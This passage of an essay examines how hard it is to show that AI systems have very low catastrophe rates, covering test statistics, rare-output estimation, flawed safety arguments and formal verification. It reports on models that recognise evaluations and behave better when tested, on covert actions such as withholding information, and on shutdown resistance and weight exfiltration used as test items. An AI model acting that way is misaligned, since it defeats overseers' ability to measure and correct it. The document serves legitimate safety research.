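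The strong prior belief must then come from another source, perhaps the record of the people who built the system. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester had no view of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. For superintelligence, n is zero unless earlier AI systems are similar enough to count. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity even between ordinary programs.

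*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. British nuclear guidance from around the time of the two papers was blunter, telling assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

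Readers have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with a universal limit of about that size. They denied this in a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and called the idea that all systems share one limit absurd. By then, cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now about the simulation itself and the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct.

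In tests of language models, another AI model often grades the answers. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In a test of a billion answers, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms, and if the tested model gave ten dangerous answers, someone would have to find them among those. If the grader fails to recognise some kind of danger, no number of trials will reveal it.

### Why redundant programs fail together

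If no test can establish a failure rate of one in a billion, a developer might hope to reach that rate by combining parts whose higher failure rates can be established by testing. For example, three teams could write the same program separately, and the system could run all three versions and take a majority vote. The system would fail only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the vote fails about three times in a trillion.

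Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for hardware failures caused by wear, provided the components have separate power supplies and sufficient shielding, but reject it for programming errors. They calculate that such a voting system, running once per second for an hour, has about a one in 100 million chance of failing if failures are independent, but that without independence the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

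In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together so often that Knight and Leveson could reject the assumption with 99% confidence.

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even when the teams make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two teams' programs gets a random tenth of the hard ones wrong and everything else right. Each program fails once in 1,000 runs, and both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate you would get by multiplying their individual failure rates.

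Redundancy still helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that separately written versions of a program can be expected to be more reliable than a single version. But it is hard to know how much more reliable. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run them for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently, which would make the system seem hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

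### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one-in-a-million chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from Anthropic. For a specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without drawing a million samples.

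Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst in a large deployment. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁵. The method assumes the exponent keeps shrinking by the same proportion, here a sixth, with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 100,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 3,000, and the worst in a million about 1 in 780. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. They fit the trend to only the ten highest values in the test.

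To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

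The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Here the researchers varied the instructions a business might give the model, and forecast what share of 100,000 such instructions would lead it to choose the misaligned answer.

This method improves on counting failures, and a developer could use it to find a danger before release. It is much weaker as evidence that a danger is absent. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the trend holds only if the worst queries are more extreme versions of the merely bad ones. If a model did something terrible only when it saw a particular code phrase, the ten worst ordinary queries would not reveal it.

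In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, studied much rarer events in much smaller models. They took networks of one, two and four layers and asked how often random text from a given source would make each network output one particular token (a word or piece of a word). To find the true probabilities, they ran each network about four billion times per source, and they chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

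Importance sampling methods make a rare event common in testing, then correct the estimate for the added frequency. Suppose a network fails only when a text contains a certain word, which appears in one text in a million. A tester can put the word into half the test texts and count each failure as two millionths of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, but the tester first has to find the word that triggers the failures.

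Wu and Hilton's other approach uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Their best method splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into over four billion synthetic ones. The estimate can be good even if nobody has found an input that triggers the output, provided the two parts really are independent.

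Importance sampling performed best in these experiments, and both approaches beat plain counting. Wu and Hilton still think methods based on activations could be useful, because in some networks searching for a trigger is hopeless. They give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given output. Anyone can still estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

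Importance sampling looks worse in a follow-up by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that it often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. If one in ten sets of activations gets a little closer to producing the token, and one in ten of those gets closer still, nine such stages lead to a one-in-a-billion event without the tester having to observe anything rarer than one in ten.

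Parulekar and Liu's staged method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophes should probably prefer. The staged method also produced some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to their statistical model fitting the real activations poorly.

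Other work deals with whole answers from more realistic models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling. Researchers alter a model's activations to make an unsafe near-copy, collect answers from the copy, and weight them by how likely the original would be to give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of harm of around one in 10,000. If they had instead taken 500 samples from the original and found no harmful answers, they could have put only an upper bound of 0.6% on the probability of harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for ten openly available models and two frontier ones, but only for excessive use of computing resources.

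These rates are still far above the one in 10¹⁵ per action that a widely used system would need to keep its yearly risk of catastrophe at one in a million. Researchers have checked estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion for single words produced by tiny networks. But Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long chains of output, such as making and carrying out a plan.

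### Models that recognise a test

All of these results assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of those in operation, and Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. For ordinary software, this assumption can fail when users find new purposes for the software or when an attacker searches for inputs that no tester tried. For an AI system, it can also fail if the system recognises a test and behaves differently.

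Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those, while treating the rest like real use. Then n clean tests count as only n(1 − r), and the upper bound on the failure rate in real use rises to 3/(n(1 − r)). If the model recognises 99% of tests, a million clean tests count as 10,000. If it recognises all of them, clean tests provide no evidence about how often it fails in real use.

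In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers manipulated this awareness and found that it made covert actions less frequent, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

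In the extreme case, o3's whole improvement could have come from recognising 97% of the tests as tests, while its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the two failure rates do not rule it out.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated set of tests, the model had said it suspected it was being tested. This figure is best read as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

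The best reply is that testers can vary their tests and look inside the model. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by running them on prompts that resemble real use. These should be harder to distinguish from real use than an invented scenario about a company's secret files. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that this approach loses resolution as events become rarer. Developers can also keep measuring after release, when the inputs are real. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning of how close a model is to an undesired behaviour. This could work for harms that build up gradually, but it does not help against a model that behaves well until it can do something irreversible.

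Anthropic identified activity inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising artificial situations, and suppressed it during the tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some of them, so the awareness had been improving the results, and suppressing it removed at least some of that effect. The researchers could not be sure they had found all of this activity, and interfering with a network's activations may change its behaviour for unrelated reasons.

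Wu and Hilton offer a more ambitious idea for assessing a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers would define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in real use. They would then use the model's activations to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour across that distribution. The estimate would cover inputs that the model had never been shown, so the model would have no opportunity to behave well just for the test.

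Using this range requires showing an even lower failure rate. If the range gives each real input only a millionth of the probability it has in use, then showing that the failure rate in use is below one in a billion requires showing that the rate across the range is below 10⁻¹⁵. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because their network was small enough to run four billion times. No one could run a frontier model 10¹⁵ times, so confidence in such an estimate would have to rest on an argument about how the network computes.

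## How the chance of a mistaken argument limits confidence

An argument about how a network computes may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and the probability it yields takes no account of that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the probability is very small. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is:

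P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is 10% if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The overall risk is therefore about one in a thousand, a million times the reported figure.

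| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

Making the reported figure a million times smaller barely changes the overall risk, because almost all of that risk comes from the other two numbers. Even in the last row, which is Ord and colleagues' own example, the overall risk is a thousand times the reported figure.

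"Probing the Improbable" uses retractions of biomedical papers to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed. The raw retraction rate was about six in 100,000, but a statistical model put it between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted. A safety report may be written more carefully than the average biomedical paper, but it is hard to believe that it is written a million times more carefully.

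The risk if the argument is flawed is usually harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so readers who find the flaw return to roughly the estimate they had before reading it. For superintelligence, that estimate is a forecast. Someone who would put the risk at 10% without Bengio's argument, and the chance that the argument is flawed at 1%, should put the risk from a system built to his design at about one in a thousand, even if his theorem gives a much smaller number. With the same 1% chance of a flaw, someone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of extinction would put the risk at about one in a hundred.

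When an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, uncertainty about the argument can raise that estimate much more than lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. If the estimate were 50%, uncertainty could lower it as easily as raise it.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, which includes the asteroid's position and speed and ignores some of the other planets, and finally does the calculation. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate given the theory, and the calculation has a 99.5% chance of being correct, then the whole argument is sound with probability 0.999 × 0.99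 × 0.995, or about 98.4%.

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. Errors of theory are rarer and harder to catch. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

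The usual example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to a model that neglected the contribution of lithium-7 in the fuel. They give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, as does the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

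The official history, however, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the bomb's designers thought a yield of 15 megatons was possible. Eleven days before the test, they sent the task force an upper limit on the yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already used a higher limit of his own to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

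The planners had no such margin for fallout. Mike, an earlier hydrogen bomb test, had left surprisingly little contamination, apparently because most of the debris had dispersed in the upper atmosphere. Partly for that reason, they thought they could run the Castle tests without evacuating nearby atolls. Bravo's debris came down much sooner than expected, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the yield had been as predicted. Correcting the mistake about the fuel would therefore not have protected the islanders, because the argument for leaving them there depended on a separate model of fallout.

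### Two failure rates for the Space Shuttle

In January 1986, hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

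The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials set those figures aside because the flights had been unmanned, and maintained that the probability of success in a manned programme was necessarily close to 1.

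On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded O-rings to a depth of a third of their radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a new bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because something is happening that its designers do not understand.

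NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but its main formula was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some measurements were twice what the curve predicted. If the model predicted erosion of a third of the radius, that error alone made two-thirds quite possible. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable. Even a calculation done without mistakes would have been poor evidence that the joint was safe if it used this model.

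Suppose someone had been 99% sure of the managers' figure before the first launch and 1% sure of the engineers'. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 0.025% on the managers' figure and 22% on the engineers', so the accident should have raised this person's confidence in the engineers' figure from 1% to about 90%. Similarly, if a catastrophe happens after an argument put its chance at one in a billion, the most likely explanation is that the argument was flawed.

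### Trinity and the colliders

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the American bomb project. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation for Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test.

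For such a fire to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy that escapes because air is transparent. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that colliding nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than measurements of similar reactions suggested. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

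If pessimistic assumptions like these leave enough margin, the calculation can contain many mistakes and its conclusion can still be true. But they don't help against a process that the model leaves out. The report acknowledges that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. It ends by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

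Bethe was more confident. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished online in 2020, he argued that the calculation required little extrapolation. The particles involved had less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and quantum mechanics had always agreed with experiment in that range. That agreement is a good reason to trust the theory, but a weaker reason to think the model was complete. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts a popular claim that the risk was three in a million, and Bethe's reply that ignition was "simply impossible". Even if his argument implies that ignition was impossible, only the first product in the formula becomes zero.

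Particle colliders raised similar fears, including that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An analysis using this evidence put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

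The RHIC safety report overlooked the fact that observers can exist only where planets and stars have survived, so they would find their own surroundings intact even if such disasters were common elsewhere. Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out when RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The episode shows that expert safety reports can have serious gaps, but it is no evidence that the collider was dangerous.

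The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create a black hole. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who analysed that risk, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk described in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million, and the risk of catastrophe given a flaw were also one in a million, the total would still be 10⁻¹².

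Ord and colleagues imagined accepting at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, which they thought nobody could assume without further argument. That last claim is the most debatable part of their case, because even if the safety argument failed, a disaster would still require the collider to make black holes, and those black holes to survive and grow fast enough to be dangerous. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all this happening far below 0.15%, but would have to defend the figure.

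### Reducing the chance of a flaw

A second argument for the same conclusion can help a great deal. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But a shared weakness removes much of this benefit, as it did for the reactor's backup generators. If a tenth of each argument's 1% comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed is roughly one in 925. Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption can't bring the chance that all of them are flawed below one in 1,000.

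The LHC's black hole analysis uses three arguments. First, any black hole would quickly evaporate. Second, if black holes did not evaporate, they probably could not shed their electric charge either, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Third, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The first two arguments depend on current ideas about black hole physics, so one discovery could undermine both. The third adds more confidence because it relies heavily on astronomical observations, though it still needs a model of how black holes form and grow.

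Anyone who claims that arguments are independent therefore has to list what each one depends on and look for overlaps. If an AI developer offers a mathematical proof and a set of tests, but both use the same definition of harm, both will miss any catastrophe that the definition leaves out. Different authors may also overlook the same thing because they share training and expectations.

Machine-checked proofs can almost eliminate mistakes of reasoning. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the proof in a form that a computer could check step by step. A similar check would remove the 0.5% chance of a calculation error from the asteroid example, but the total chance of a flaw would fall only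 from 1.6% to 1.1%, because most of that chance comes from the model. People also have to make sure that the computer checked the statement they care about.

Reviewers who try to find flaws in an argument are more useful than ones who only read it. NASA had a separate group that tested the shuttle's flight software as a sceptical customer would, and it treated any error it found as very serious. Feynman thought this checking was of the highest quality, unlike NASA's treatment of the boosters, and opposed management's suggestions to cut it. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar contest for safety reports, in which one team assesses the risk and another tries to show that it is real. If an argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and hostile reviewers would catch 80% of flaws, the chance falls to about 0.2% when they find none. A second team that tends to miss the same flaws might lower it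 only slightly more.

A good record can also give people reason to trust a method. If the method predicts both small and large accidents, people can compare its predictions with what happens. By the rule for failure-free tests, 3,000 sound arguments in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 arguments of that kind is flawed. But someone has to establish that the arguments were sound. RHIC ran safely for five years on a flawed safety argument, so counting the years without a disaster would have wrongly suggested that the argument was sound.

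### Small probabilities that people rightly trust

Any argument might be flawed, but it can still be reasonable to believe that an event has a very small probability. The chance of a flaw raises that probability substantially only if the event is much more likely when the argument is flawed. For example, a lottery ticket with six numbers out of 49 has about a one in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has rigged the draw. An ordinary buyer's chance of winning is no better in a rigged draw than in a fair one, so the overall chance stays at about one in 14 million or less.

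Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose a reported risk is one in a billion. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept that figure, and a 10% chance that they are right to raise it to one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million, or 100 times the reported risk.

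A related worry is that anyone could stop a project by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises such a vast reward that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over your wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which will not persuade critics of those forecasts. The flaw formula doesn't justify inventing a 10% risk either. Anyone who uses that figure has to explain how the catastrophe could happen and why it is that likely.

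### Airliners and a first superintelligence

The safety argument for an airliner can be flawed too. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification although one of its flight-control functions could push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before regulators worldwide grounded the fleet. People can still trust airliners in general because they can rely on the flight record as well as certification arguments. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, with far fewer than one fatal accident per million flights, and this record includes the accidents that resulted from flawed arguments.

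A new type of aircraft has less of a safety record, but most of its parts and materials are familiar. Feynman writes that engineers usually develop an aircraft engine by testing the materials first, then components such as bearings, and finally the complete engine, so they find most faults early, when fixes are cheap. To certify an engine, US aviation regulators wanted two samples to run for twice the intended operating time without failure, and they counted even a cracked turbine blade as a failure.

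Unlike in ordinary engine design, NASA designed and assembled the shuttle's main engine all at once, with relatively little study of its parts. The engine had about 16 serious failures in some 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would appear in the next 250,000 seconds, which works out to a chance of one in 500 per engine per mission. Training a large neural network is closer to this than to ordinary engine design, because developers train the whole network at once and then look for faults.

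A first superintelligence would have no operating record, and its developers might not get a second chance after a serious mistake. The British limit for risks to the public is one in 10,000 a year, which gives some idea of the confidence needed. If a flawed safety argument would mean a 10% risk of catastrophe, an argument covering one year of operation must have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed to meet that limit. To bring the risk below one in a million, that chance would have to be below one in 100,000. Nobody has a record of AI safety arguments that could justify such a low figure, so a developer aiming for one in a million would also have to show that a flaw would probably not lead to catastrophe.

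## Proving safety against a model of the world

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, so it could in principle support claims of failure rates far lower than any test can confirm. Computer scientists have used formal verification for decades to prove that programs meet precise requirements. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed applying it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They called this the only path to AGI that humans could be certain of controlling. In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell, described a wider family of methods they named guaranteed safe AI.

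These methods share three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks, by proof or a weaker method, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI proposes an output, which takes effect only if the verifier passes it.

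### A pressure tank

Suppose a computer controls the pressure in a tank. The safety specification is that the pressure always stays below 10 bar. Once a second, the computer reads a gauge and decides whether to run a pump. In the world model, the pressure rises by 0.2 to 0.5 bar each second while the pump is on and falls by 0.1 to 0.3 bar each second while it is off. The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar. The computer runs the pump only when the gauge reads less than 9.3 bar.

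The verifier has two cases to check. If the gauge reads less than 9.3 bar, the true pressure is below 9.4 bar, so a second later it is below 9.9 bar. If the gauge reads 9.3 bar or more, the pump is off and the pressure falls. A tank that starts below 9.9 bar therefore stays below 9.9 bar. This argument covers every possible sequence of readings over any length of time, whereas testing would cover only a sample.

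The model gives ranges but no probabilities, which specialists call nondeterminism. The proof therefore has to hold even if the pump adds 0.5 bar every second. A model is a sound overapproximation if its ranges include everything the real tank can do. Such a model can be vague and still support a reliable proof. But if the real pump occasionally adds 0.8 bar, a tank at 9.3 bar could show 9.2 on the gauge and reach 10.1 a second later, exceeding its limit even though the proof contains no mistake.

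A quantitative guarantee accounts for this possibility. Suppose engineers can show that the chance of the real tank leaving the model's ranges is at most one in a billion in any given second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the tank stays within the model all year, and its pressure therefore stays below 10 bar, with probability at least (1 − 10⁻⁹)^31,500,000, or about 96.9%. For a single day the figure is 99.991%. Both figures depend on the one-in-a-billion bound, which the proof does not establish. Confirming that bound by running a tank without failures would take about 95 years.

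### Degrees of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 4 for one is not equivalent to level 4 for another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
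| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against scientists' own models | Plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
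| 5 | None needed; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and humans audit piece by piece | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
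| 9 | – | – | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The tank's verifier is at level 10, but its specification is only at level 3, because it covers one property that is easy to write down. A program that sorts a list is an example of level 5 for the world model. Whether it sorts correctly does not depend on anything outside the computer, so the proof needs no description of the outside world.

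### From pressure to harm

The original proof would not be enough if the specification were "do not harm people". The controller could keep the pressure low by venting steam into a room where someone is working, and the proof would still hold. An engineer could forbid venting while the room is occupied, but would then have to add the room, the workers and a sensor that detects them to the world model. Switching off the pump can also hurt people if a hospital uses the steam to sterilise instruments. Each new rule deals with one way of causing harm, and there is no obvious point at which the rules would cover them all.

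A general definition of harm is no easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it and the world they live in. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

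Replacing harm with something measurable creates another problem. Hospital admissions may track harm fairly well in ordinary life, but an AI that had to keep them low could do so by persuading sick people to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers also cannot learn the specification from people's choices alone, because many different goals can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. Bengio's own later design uses no formula for harm and relies on a predictor's estimate of it.

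The world model also gets harder to build, because it now has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and note that such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They suggest treating people like the pump in the tank model, by specifying a range of things each person might do and requiring safety for all of them. That could work for a self-driving car, since there is a limit to how fast a pedestrian can run. But a chatbot's reader might do almost anything after seeing an answer, so a strict verifier would have to block nearly every answer.

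Proponents also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, an adequate world model must be possible. But proving safety is harder, because the proof needs a model that covers every plan, while an AI that wants to seize power only needs a model good enough for one plan to work. The AI's model might also be in a form that nobody can audit.

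### Why an untrusted AI could supply the proof

Proponents think proofs are worth pursuing, even though the components are so hard to build, because tests can miss failures. A tester samples some inputs, while an attacker or a misaligned AI can search for the one input that causes a failure. The more capable the searcher, the weaker a clean test record is as evidence of safety. A proof covers every case within the model, including cases that nobody thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible".

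The next premise is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 1,022,117 takes some searching. Checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. Similarly, the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker of only about 300 lines of code whose running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

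People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, because the checker rejects the proof if the AI makes a mistake or tries to deceive them. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed a version of this idea called proof-carrying code. A program comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

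Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply formal proof to the deployed AI itself. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of large networks look too messy to verify. Developers would instead train a network to discover a useful algorithm, then use other AI tools to extract the algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a network's advantage is in learning, so the rewritten code should not perform worse. They concede that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. Having a separate AI inspect the network and extract the algorithm might avoid this problem.

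Dalrymple and colleagues would let the AI remain a black box as long as the verifier checks each output. They also suggest training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it learns little about the outside world.

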